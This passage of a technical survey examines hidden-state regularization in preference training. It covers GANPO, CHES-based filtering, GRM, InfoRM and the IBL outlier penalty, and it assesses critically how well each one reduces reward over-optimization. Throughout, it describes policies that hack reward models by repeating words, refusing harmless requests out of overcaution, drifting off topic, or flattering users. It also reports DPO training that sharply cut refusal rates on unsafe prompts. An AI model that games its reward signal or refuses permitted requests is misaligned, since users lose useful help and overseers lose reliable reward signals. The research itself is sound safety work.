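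A large hidden distance can also be a false alarm, because a network can store the same information in a different place. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) describes cases where measurements fitted to the base model recovered only 0.78 to 0.88 of an effect after post-training. Refitting the measurements to the trained model raised this to 0.94 to 0.97. Most of the apparent loss was re-encoding, which a squared-distance penalty would still have penalized.

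### GANPO: a discriminator as the penalty

GANPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, adds a discriminator-based penalty to DPO or a similar loss. They call it the first latent-space regularizer for preference optimization of language models, although the earlier method FPO already constrained sparse features. Training alternates between the discriminators and the policy:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Run both answers through the policy and the frozen reference model, and keep the final-layer states. This gives four sets: $h_{\text{ref}}^+$ and $h_\theta^+$ for the chosen answers, $h_{\text{ref}}^-$ and $h_\theta^-$ for the rejected ones.
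2. Update a "positive" discriminator so that it scores the reference's chosen states above the policy's chosen states, and those above the reference's rejected states.
3. Update a "negative" discriminator to rank the reference's rejected states first, the policy's rejected states next, and the reference's chosen states last.
4. Update the policy on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ with $\lambda=1$. The added term rewards the policy for raising its chosen states' scores under the positive discriminator and its rejected states' scores under the negative one.

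Each discriminator is a small transformer, with two layers for the 2-billion-parameter model and four for the 8-billion one. It reads the hidden states of a whole answer and returns a raw score $C(h)$. Adversarial training of this kind is notoriously unstable, so Jiang and colleagues use a relativistic loss, which judges each state against the average of the opposing set. With $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the average scores of policy and reference states,

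$$\tilde D(h)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(C(h)-m_\theta\big)&\text{for reference states},\\ \sigma\big(C(h)-m_{\text{ref}}\big)&\text{for policy states},\end{cases}$$

and the discriminator minimizes $\text{BCE}(h_{\text{ref}},h_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\log\tilde D(h_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}\log(1-\tilde D(h_\theta))$. The policy's term is the same quantity with the opposite sign, once for each discriminator:

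$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\text{BCE}_{\text{pos}}(h_{\text{ref}}^+,h_\theta^+)-\text{BCE}_{\text{neg}}(h_{\text{ref}}^-,h_\theta^-).$$

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with the best possible discriminator, this loss yields a true divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match. The proof covers a discriminator that only separates reference from policy. In steps 2 and 3, each discriminator must also handle the ranking against the other kind of answer, so the actual algorithm only approximates the divergence.

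GANPO trains the policy to imitate the reference model's hidden states rather than a stronger model's, because a stronger model's states would differ so much from the policy's that the discriminator could separate them by superficial style and would stop giving a useful gradient. The drawback, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the policy inherits the reference's defects. GANPO lengthened training by only 4 to 5% for DPO, which runs a reference model anyway, but by 34 to 50% for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

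### What GANPO's results show

Jiang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. GANPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 in all four comparisons, with almost no change in answer length.

| Model and base method | Win rate, without → with GANPO | Length-controlled, without → with GANPO | Length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
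| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 22.76 → 24.17 | 27.79 → 29.69 | 1.90 |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 30.66 → 31.37 | 36.03 → 36.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 33.90 → 35.23 | 32.34 → 33.87 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.09 → 46.11 | 48.31 → 50.48 | 2.17 |

The paper's text gives the length-controlled gain over DPO on Gemma2-2B as 1.41 points, but that figure is the raw win-rate gain. The length-controlled gain in the paper's table is 1.90 points.

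None of the four gains exceeds the threshold of about 3 points for a paired comparison on 805 prompts, even before allowing for differences between training runs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists an official AlpacaEval error of 1.3 points for a DPO model with a 16.8% win rate, which matches the simple formula behind that threshold. If the comparisons were independent, all four would show gains by chance one time in sixteen. They share prompts and training data, so the pattern is somewhat weaker evidence than that. A small real effect is plausible.

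Other modifications of DPO have done poorly under stricter testing. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared many variants on grade-school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five seeds each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher, but even that difference was not significant after correction for 19 comparisons. GANPO's benchmark is different, but with this much variation between seeds, its gains would be indistinguishable from noise if each configuration had a single run.

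The temperature tests look more impressive. Jiang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1.5 on Gemma2-2B. Judged by a separate reward model, GANPO beat DPO over most of this range, and its lead in win rate grew at temperatures of 1 and above. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit formatting instructions, DPO's strict accuracy fell by nearly 20% between temperatures 0 and 1, while GANPO's fell less. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a better-preserved internal structure. A simpler possible explanation is that GANPO's policy has sharper token probabilities, so the same temperature adds less randomness. Comparing the models at equal entropy instead of equal temperature would distinguish the two explanations.

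The training curves give some support to the more mundane explanation. GANPO runs reached larger implicit-reward margins than DPO runs. In DPO, that margin is zero at the reference model and grows as the policy's log-probabilities on the pairs move away from it. By this measure, the GANPO policy had moved further from the reference than the DPO policy, despite the extra restraint. It may simply have learned the preferences faster. DPO with a smaller $\beta$ or a longer run would be the natural control, but $\beta$ was 0.1 throughout.

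The experiment closest to a test of reward hacking compared two ways of scoring very random text. Jiang and colleagues sampled answers at temperatures 1.5 and 2.0 and scored them with an ordinary reward model trained on UltraFeedback, with the discriminator, and with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. The ordinary reward model's correlation with the gold score was 0.14 at temperature 1.5 and −0.50 at 2.0, while the discriminator's was 0.59 and 0.52. The gap is large, but text sampled at such temperatures is often broken, and a network that recognizes normal hidden states could do well just by giving gibberish low scores. The experiment also did not optimize a policy against either scorer or plot gold reward against proxy reward, so it does not establish that GANPO delays over-optimization.

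GANPO and DPO scored practically the same on other benchmarks. GANPO was 0.30 points higher in mathematics, 0.09 lower in general knowledge, 0.33 higher in logical inference and 0.39 higher in truthfulness. This is at least mild evidence that the penalty does no harm.

An ablation on Gemma2-2B compared discriminators by length-controlled win rate. The transformer scored 29.69 and a simpler network scored 27.52. A fixed squared-error critic, in effect a final-layer LDIFS, scored 27.03, below the 27.79 of plain DPO. Both the critic's deficit of 0.76 against DPO and the transformer's lead of 2.66 over the critic are well within the noise. The comparison also put squared distance at a disadvantage, since it used only the final layer, which Mukhoti and colleagues had already found ineffective, and the same $\lambda=1$ as the discriminators despite the different scale of the loss. The result doesn't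 support the idea that staying close in squared distance improves a chat model, but it hardly rules it out.

### Likelihood displacement and the CHES score

Hidden states can also be used to identify which preference pairs will do damage, rather than as a penalty. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one, which they call likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good answers, but catastrophic if it shifts to answers with the opposite meaning.

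Preference training on a single prompt with one-word answers produced catastrophic shifts, in which the preferred answer lost probability to answers with the opposite meaning. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

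The cause is geometric. The logit of a token $z$ is the inner product of the hidden state with $W_z$, that token's row of the output matrix. To widen the gap between the chosen token $y^+$ and the rejected token $y^-$, a gradient step moves the hidden state along $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with $y^+$. As an illustration, let one dimension stand for negation and another for emphasis, with No = (2, 0) as the chosen token, Never = (3, 1) as the rejected token and Yes = (−2, 0) as a third token. The hidden state then moves along (−1, −1), and a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of "No" by $-2\eta$, of "Never" by $-4\eta$ and of "Yes" by $+2\eta$. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both.

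For longer answers, the hidden states along the answer matter too. Razin and colleagues analyse small gradient steps and treat the hidden states as freely adjustable. In that model, overlap between the two answers' states tends to push the chosen answer's probability down. They turn the result into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2.$$

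Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of answer $y$. The first term measures the overlap between the two answers' summed states, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's overlap with itself. The exact theory weights each pair of positions by a coefficient. The score sets all these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice.

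The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. A higher score always went with a larger fall in the chosen answers' log-probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups the log-probability rose. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two answers' last hidden states predicted displacement.

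In a practical test on safety, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from an already fairly safe model and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so the two answers in most pairs were very similar. Training reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (normalized for length, because long rejected answers otherwise score high) raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less.

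Filtering beat a penalty in this experiment, but the penalty acted on output probabilities, and the experiment did not compare filtering with a penalty on hidden states. A hidden-state penalty such as LDIFS could help or hurt, because it would limit how far training moves the states but also preserve the overlap in the reference model that causes the problem. It is also unclear how much the CHES score adds to common sense here. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score highest, so dropping every such pair would remove many of the same examples without using hidden states.

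The gains from filtering have not carried over to general chat. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%. Keeping the 90% of pairs that passed a CHES filter lowered it to 8.1%, and keeping half lowered it to 6.2%. Filtering again did better than adding an SFT term to DPO, which gave 4.3% on the full data. Computing the CHES scores took 50 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes of training. Pang and colleagues ran these baselines to compare with their own method, which uses pairs with nearly equal ratings as plain demonstrations, so they may not have tuned the baselines thoroughly. Still, the result fits a remark by Razin and colleagues that displacement is probably often benign in ordinary instruction-following.

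Work on the loss function supports the same conclusion. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the DPO loss with one that consistently reduces displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability. The resulting models score slightly better than DPO models on coding, worse on science and technical subjects, and about the same on everything else. Displacement seems to be a hazard when both answers in a pair are refusals, but a poor guide to chat quality in other cases.

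## Shaping the hidden states of the reward model

Restraining the policy leaves the reward model's errors in place. Other methods regularize the reward model's hidden states to reduce those errors. A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar text depends on what these states still encode after training.

### How a new reward head damages old features

In a standard reward model, a linear reward head with random initial weights $u$ replaces the language model's output matrix, and the score is $r=u\cdot h$. The gradient of the reward-model loss with respect to the chosen answer's hidden state is then

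$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}}{\partial h_c}=-\sigma(r_r-r_c)\,u,$$

and the rejected answer's gradient has the opposite sign. At the first step the two scores are nearly equal and the factor $\sigma$ is about ½. Training therefore pushes every chosen state along $u$ and every rejected state against it, although $u$ is still random. Features that took the whole of pretraining to build shift to suit an arbitrary direction. They shift most on text like the training data, so the head ends up fitted to altered features and can misjudge text whose features changed less. Kumar and colleagues described this distortion in 2022, mainly for image models.

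Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for distortion from a randomly initialized head in preference learning. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 8,000 comparisons, either updating the whole network or freezing it and training only the head. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, full training scored 65.1% and the frozen network 68.8%. On human judgments from MT-Bench, they scored 67.7% and 67.6%. The 3.7-point gap on HHH-Alignment is weak evidence of distortion, because the test has only a couple of hundred comparisons and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. With 40,000 comparisons or more, full training did better on both tests. Any harm from the random head seems to matter mainly when preference data are scarce.

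### GRM keeps the language-model head

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is the Generalizable Reward Model, or GRM. It keeps the original output matrix next to the new reward head, and both read the same hidden states. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where the second term is a text-generation loss on the language-model head. Hidden states that drift too far to support writing raise this loss. GRM does not compare states with those of a reference model, as LDIFS does. It lets them move as long as they remain useful for generating text.

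The text loss has three versions. One is the DPO loss, with the original model as reference. Another is DPO with the reference model removed, which saves memory. The simplest trains only on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c|x)\big)\big].$$

This loss is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its gradient is the usual one multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\log\pi_{\text{LM}})$, which lies between $\beta/2$ and $\beta$ and is nearly $\beta$ for any long answer. With the default values $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, GRM in effect adds a plain SFT loss with weight 0.001. This small weight can still matter because the log-probability of a long answer can have a magnitude in the hundreds, while the reward loss starts at about 0.69. When Yang and colleagues tried plain SFT loss, a weight of 0.001 did about as well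 as the default.

They motivate the text losses by training the reward model against an adversary, a policy that maximizes the learned reward under a KL penalty:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta)+\gamma\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner problem has the same exact solution that DPO starts from, and its maximum value is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)]$. If the reward averages zero over some fixed set of answers, this value equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi^*-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on that set. Using the chosen answers as the set gives an SFT loss on $\pi^*$. Rewriting part of the reward loss in terms of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss. But the derivation requires $\pi^*$ to be the exact optimum for the reward, whereas GRM replaces it with a separate head that only shares hidden states with the reward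 head. The theory doesn't guarantee that the resulting reward model resists an adversary, so the evidence for GRM is experimental.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Yang and colleagues trained on subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on held-out pairs from the same collection as well as the two unfamiliar benchmarks. The accuracies for the 2-billion-parameter model, in percent, were:

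| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM, SFT loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
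| 400,000 | GRM, DPO loss | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM trained with the SFT loss on 40,000 pairs did better on both unfamiliar tests than the standard model trained on ten times the data. The gain on familiar pairs was smaller, between 1 and 3 points.

GRM might improve because it protects its features, or because it learns the preference information in the chosen answers twice. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with ordinary pretraining text, which contains no preferences. With 400,000 pairs, the results barely changed (79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench), which supports the first explanation. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 74.5%, about halfway between the standard model and GRM, so the chosen answers also seem to help when data are scarce.

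The gain is sensitive to the weight. With plain SFT loss and 40,000 pairs, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.005 reduced accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%.

On RewardBench, a broader benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter GRM with a linear head averaged 78.3% after training on 40,000 pairs, against 68.2% for the standard model. Most of the ten-point gap came from the reasoning questions, where GRM scored 82.5% and the standard model 57.9%. But a model trained with label smoothing, a generic guard against overconfidence, scored 79.7% on the same questions, so the standard model's low score may reflect an unlucky training run. With 400,000 pairs, the gap in average score was 3.2 points. With full training, an 8-billion-parameter GRM reached 87.0%, against 84.7% for a published reward model with the same starting model and training data.

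### GRM under optimization

To test for over-optimization, Yang and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and 20,000 labelled pairs. In best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 405 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5. Beyond a KL of 4, or about 150 answers, the gold reward for some baselines stopped rising or fell while their proxy reward kept rising. With GRM, both rewards kept rising. For 7-billion-parameter proxies, the average gold reward reached about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard model.

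PPO exploited the baseline reward models faster. The policies' gold scores began to fall early in training, and some policies collapsed into repeating words or refusing harmless requests. With GRM, gold reward rose along with proxy reward. GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts, preferring the GRM-trained policy on 68 and the policy trained with the standard reward model on 27 (73 and 21 with the larger reward models). The standard error of the 41-point gap is about 9 points, so sampling noise over prompts cannot explain the gap, but this error does not account for variation between training runs.

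These curves are limited because the PPO runs had no output KL penalty. They show that GRM is harder to exploit than other reward models when nothing restrains the policy, but not how much GRM would add to a well-tuned KL penalty.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 25% of the training pairs. This worsened over-optimization for most baselines, but GRM still reached a gold reward above 1.0 with no significant decline. Random swaps are a mild kind of noise because they make all preferences look weaker without favouring any particular wrong feature, whereas human mistakes are often biased, for example towards longer answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may not match real noise.

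### Explicit and implicit rewards

A DPO-trained policy is also a reward model, because its probabilities imply a reward for any answer. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares this implicit reward with an explicit one, computed by a linear head on the final hidden state. Earlier work had found that the implicit reward usually ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately than the explicit one, even though the two can share the same starting model, data and loss.

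Their explanation is that the explicit reward generalizes through hidden states and the implicit reward through particular tokens. Suppose that the hidden states are fixed and only the last layer learns. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on a training pair changes the explicit reward of a new answer with hidden state $\bar h$ by

$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\,\big\langle\bar h,\;h_c-h_r\big\rangle,$$

where $g$ is positive and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. The reward rises if the new answer's state resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, whatever words it contains. For the implicit reward, every such product of hidden states has a coefficient that depends on whether the tokens match, and the coefficient can be negative when they differ. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

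The difference between implicit and explicit rewards is clearest when answers are one token long. The difference in log-probability between two tokens depends only on their rows of the output matrix, because the normalizing constant cancels. Training therefore does not change the rows of unseen tokens, and the implicit reward is the same for any two unseen answers, however good the hidden states are. Its accuracy on them is exactly 50%. An explicit head can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

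Razin and colleagues then trained all the weights of four small models to prefer agreement over disagreement with a statement, using a few fixed phrasings. When they rephrased the answers, explicit reward models scored 100% and implicit ones about 2%, far worse than guessing. In a more realistic experiment, they trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with three seeds each. Explicit rewards were more accurate on familiar answers (75.2% against 64.6%) and on paraphrased or translated ones (66.5% against 60.2%), but implicit rewards were more accurate on mathematics and code (72.0% against 62.1%). They leave the reason as an open question. The result shows that a reward model can gain robustness to new wording without gaining robustness to new subjects, or vice versa.

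Razin and colleagues also found evidence against the popular explanation that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once. The implicit reward model classified 99.3% of test cases correctly, although it could not generate any valid routes.

According to the theory, an explicit head can generalize only through what the hidden states encode, which is a reason to protect pretrained features in GRM. But preserving them unchanged is not enough, since the frozen network had the lowest accuracy on all three tests when Yang and colleagues used 40,000 pairs or more.

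### InfoRM puts a bottleneck before the reward

While GRM tries to keep information in the hidden state, InfoRM tries to remove it. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, argue that reward models go wrong because they pick up features that happen to correlate with the labels, and that a narrow channel should exclude these features. An encoder on top of the language model turns each answer into a random vector, or latent code:

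$$s=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\epsilon,\qquad\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the answer, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the encoder's outputs, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. A small network $g$ then computes the reward from $s$. In the later experiments, $s$ has 128 or 256 dimensions instead of thousands.

Mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $X$ for the input, $S$ for the code and $Y$ for the preference label, InfoRM aims to maximize

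$$I(S;Y)-\lambda\,I(X;S\,|\,Y).$$

The first term rewards a code that predicts the label. The second penalizes whatever else the code retains about the input once the label is known. Neither term is computable for real text, so training maximizes a lower bound, which takes three steps:

1. Replace $I(X;S|Y)$ with $I(X;S)$. This is never smaller, because the encoder sees only the input and the code can therefore know nothing about the label except through it.
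2. Replace $I(X;S)$ with the average KL divergence from each answer's code distribution to a fixed standard Gaussian. This overestimates the information by exactly the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and that Gaussian.
3. Replace $I(S;Y)$ with the log-likelihood of the labels under the reward network, which falls short of it by at least as much as that network falls short of the best possible predictor.

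With $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the codes of the two answers, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big)+\lambda\sum_{x\in\{x_c,x_r\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\sigma^2(x))\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The KL term is a sum over dimensions of $\tfrac12(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\log\sigma_k^2)$. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer adds nothing to the sum and carries no information about the answer. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by $\lambda=0.1$. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.69 per pair, so a dimension has to improve the predictions noticeably to reduce the total loss.

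However, the bottleneck removes only information that doesn't help predict the labels. If annotators favour long answers, length helps predict their choices and takes only one number to encode, so the objective encourages the encoder to keep it. InfoRM should help against accidental correlations in a finite dataset and against random label errors, but it has no mechanism for detecting a consistent human bias. ODIN, covered in the next section, targets length explicitly. Policies trained with InfoRM did write shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, but this might be because they moved less from their starting point.

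### InfoRM's gold-reward and judged results

Miao and colleagues simulated annotators with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained proxy reward models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and then ran PPO on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With the standard reward model, gold reward eventually fell as proxy reward rose, especially when they mislabelled 25% of the preference pairs. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising with or without the mislabelled pairs. InfoRM's performance also stayed relatively stable when the PPO prompts came from a different dataset than the preference data.

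Unlike the GRM experiments, this simulation included output KL penalties of several strengths. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.001 made the standard reward model more stable, but raising it further lowered the final gold reward. InfoRM did better than the standard reward model at every penalty strength tested. This is the strongest evidence that InfoRM reduces over-optimization, even though the models were small and the same gold model provided both the labels and the final scores.

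In experiments with human preference data, Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used GPT-4 to compare answers, showing each pair in both orders. On prompts asking for help, the InfoRM policy won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5% against a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. It beat a policy trained with an ensemble of reward models by 43.1% to 23.8%. Against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, it won by 41.1% to 25.5% on these prompts but roughly tied on the unfamiliar AlpacaFarm prompts, at 30.3% to 29.2%.

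A 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeats the comparison on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. InfoRM improved RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points but made little consistent difference on familiar data. Its policies beat those trained with a standard, unrestrained reward model in every comparison. But on prompts that test harmlessness, a standard reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM for Qwen2.5 (37.8% to 29.7%) and, slightly, for Llama3. Miao led this work too, so it extends the evidence to newer models but is not an independent replication. Work on EPPO, a penalty on activation norms covered in a later section, also compares against InfoRM.

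### Hacked answers as outliers

Miao and colleagues noticed that after a policy was trained against a standard reward model, many of its answers had InfoRM codes far from the supervised model's, and GPT-4 labelled most of these outliers as hacked. Their first detector grouped the codes into clusters and measured each cluster's distance to the nearest supervised answer. On one dataset, the measure jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared.

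The extension replaces it with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by the normal spread in its direction:

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's codes. Suppose two independent dimensions have variances of 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.5). An answer that deviates from the mean by 2 on both is $2/2=1$ standard deviation away along the first axis and $2/0.5=4$ along the second, so its distance is $\sqrt{1+16}\approx4.1$. Plain Euclidean distance treats the two axes alike, and on the same codes it failed to separate hacked answers from normal ones. The small code also makes the covariance practical to estimate, since in 128 dimensions it has only about 8,000 separate entries.

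The resulting penalty, IBL (for "information bottleneck latent"), subtracts the distance from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\gamma\,D(s)\big].$$

This is a reward deduction that a frozen model computes from the text alone, so the policy can reduce it only by writing different answers.

### The link to pessimism

The extension connects IBL to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which a policy maximizes the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Suppose that the reward is linear in fixed features, $r=\theta^\top h$, and that training yields an estimate $\hat\theta$. The true weights probably lie in an ellipsoid around it, $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)\le B$, where $\Sigma$ describes how much the features varied in the data. The lowest reward within the ellipsoid is

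$$\min_\theta\theta^\top h=\hat\theta^\top h-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}.$$

The subtracted term becomes the IBL penalty if we measure $h$ from the supervised mean. In the earlier example, the data determine the weight on the first dimension to within $\sqrt B/2$ but the weight on the second only to within $2\sqrt B$, because that dimension hardly varied. A deviation of 2 could therefore produce an error of up to $\sqrt B$ along the first dimension and $4\sqrt B$ along the second.

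The link is informative, but it is weaker than the full equivalence claimed in the extension. InfoRM's reward network is nonlinear, and its features are learned. The proof also assumes that the preference data consist of independent answers from the supervised model. In the experiments, the supervised models were trained on ShareGPT conversations and the reward models on Anthropic's preference data, so the answers came from different sources. Finally, the proof treats moving the minimum inside the average over answers as an equivalent step, but choosing the worst weights separately for each answer is in general more pessimistic than choosing one set for all answers.

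### What IBL changed

The most useful comparisons hold the InfoRM reward model fixed and vary only the restraint on the policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the IBL policy won minus the percentage it lost, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Model | Helpful prompts, against no penalty | Helpful prompts, against KL | Harmlessness prompts, against no penalty | Harmlessness prompts, against KL |
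|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +4.0 | +44.0 | +22.9 | +5.8 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.0 | +45.6 | +25.7 | +6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +12.1 | +34.8 | +21.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 | +34.2 | +15.2 | +4.1 |

On helpful prompts, InfoRM needed hardly any regularization, and the KL penalty limited its improvement while IBL did not. On harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained, IBL improved the answers and did slightly better than the KL penalty. The pattern was the same for all four models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. With two helpful prompts for every harmlessness prompt instead of equal numbers, a mix that lowers the risk of hacking, adding IBL gained only 2.3 points on helpful prompts and 8.7 on harmlessness prompts.

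The KL baseline's loss to IBL by 34 to 46 points on helpful prompts is still puzzling. The researchers chose the KL coefficient from values between 0.0001 and 1, and at 0.0001 the policy should behave almost as if it had no penalty. A KL run tuned for helpful prompts should therefore have come close to the run without a penalty. The chosen coefficient was presumably a compromise between the two kinds of prompt. Results for each kind across the full range of coefficients would show how much of IBL's advantage is due to that compromise.

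### Good outliers and hidden hacks

The evidence that hacks are outliers covers four models and fifteen datasets, which is unusually broad. But GPT-4 alone labeled which answers were hacked, using a prompt with three criteria: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and drifting off topic. These conspicuous failures change an answer drastically, so their distance from the supervised answers is not surprising. The criteria do not cover flattery or confident false claims. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so any systematic error in its judgment would affect both results.

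A reward hack can fall inside the cloud of the supervised model's responses. If the supervised model already flatters its users, flattering answers are part of the cloud. If the reward model cannot distinguish a true claim from an invented one, it gives the two similar codes, and they receive similar penalties because the distance is computed from the same code as the reward.

Unusual answers are harder to detect when the code has many dimensions. If the code has 128 dimensions and is roughly Gaussian, an ordinary supervised answer lies about $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$ from the mean, and only 1% lie beyond 13.0. An answer that is typical except for a shift of five standard deviations in one dimension has a distance of about $\sqrt{128+25}\approx12.4$. The detector that accompanies IBL, which flags answers beyond the 1% threshold, would normally miss it, and with $\gamma=0.1$ the shift would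 reduce the reward by only about 0.1. The penalty is far more sensitive to answers that are unusual in many ways at once than to answers with one exaggerated trait.

Good answers can be outliers too. If a supervised model gives short, casual replies and reinforcement learning teaches it to reason carefully, its new answers may differ from the old ones in many dimensions. IBL would penalize them as much as a hack with the same displacement, because distance doesn't measure quality. The small gains on helpful prompts suggest that this was rare in the experiments, but 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had little chance to produce anything new after one pass of PPO. The risk should increase with longer training, where the policy is meant to surpass the supervised model.

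Outliers in a standard reward model's hidden states did not reliably correspond to hacks, so the method depends on InfoRM's compressed code. The low share of outliers among answers from models trained with IBL is also not independent evidence of less hacking, because IBL directly minimizes the distance that defines an outlier. The win rates are more persuasive evidence. They fell late in training with the standard reward model but held up with InfoRM and IBL.

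### Giving the reward model access to the policy

GRM and InfoRM both freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning starts, although the policy's answers keep changing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) proposes R2M, which updates part of the reward model during reinforcement learning. An attention layer adds information from the policy's final-layer hidden states to the vector from which the reward model computes its score. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this layer and the reward head. Adding R2M to RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with the others for the same prompt, raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 2.9 to 6.1 points.

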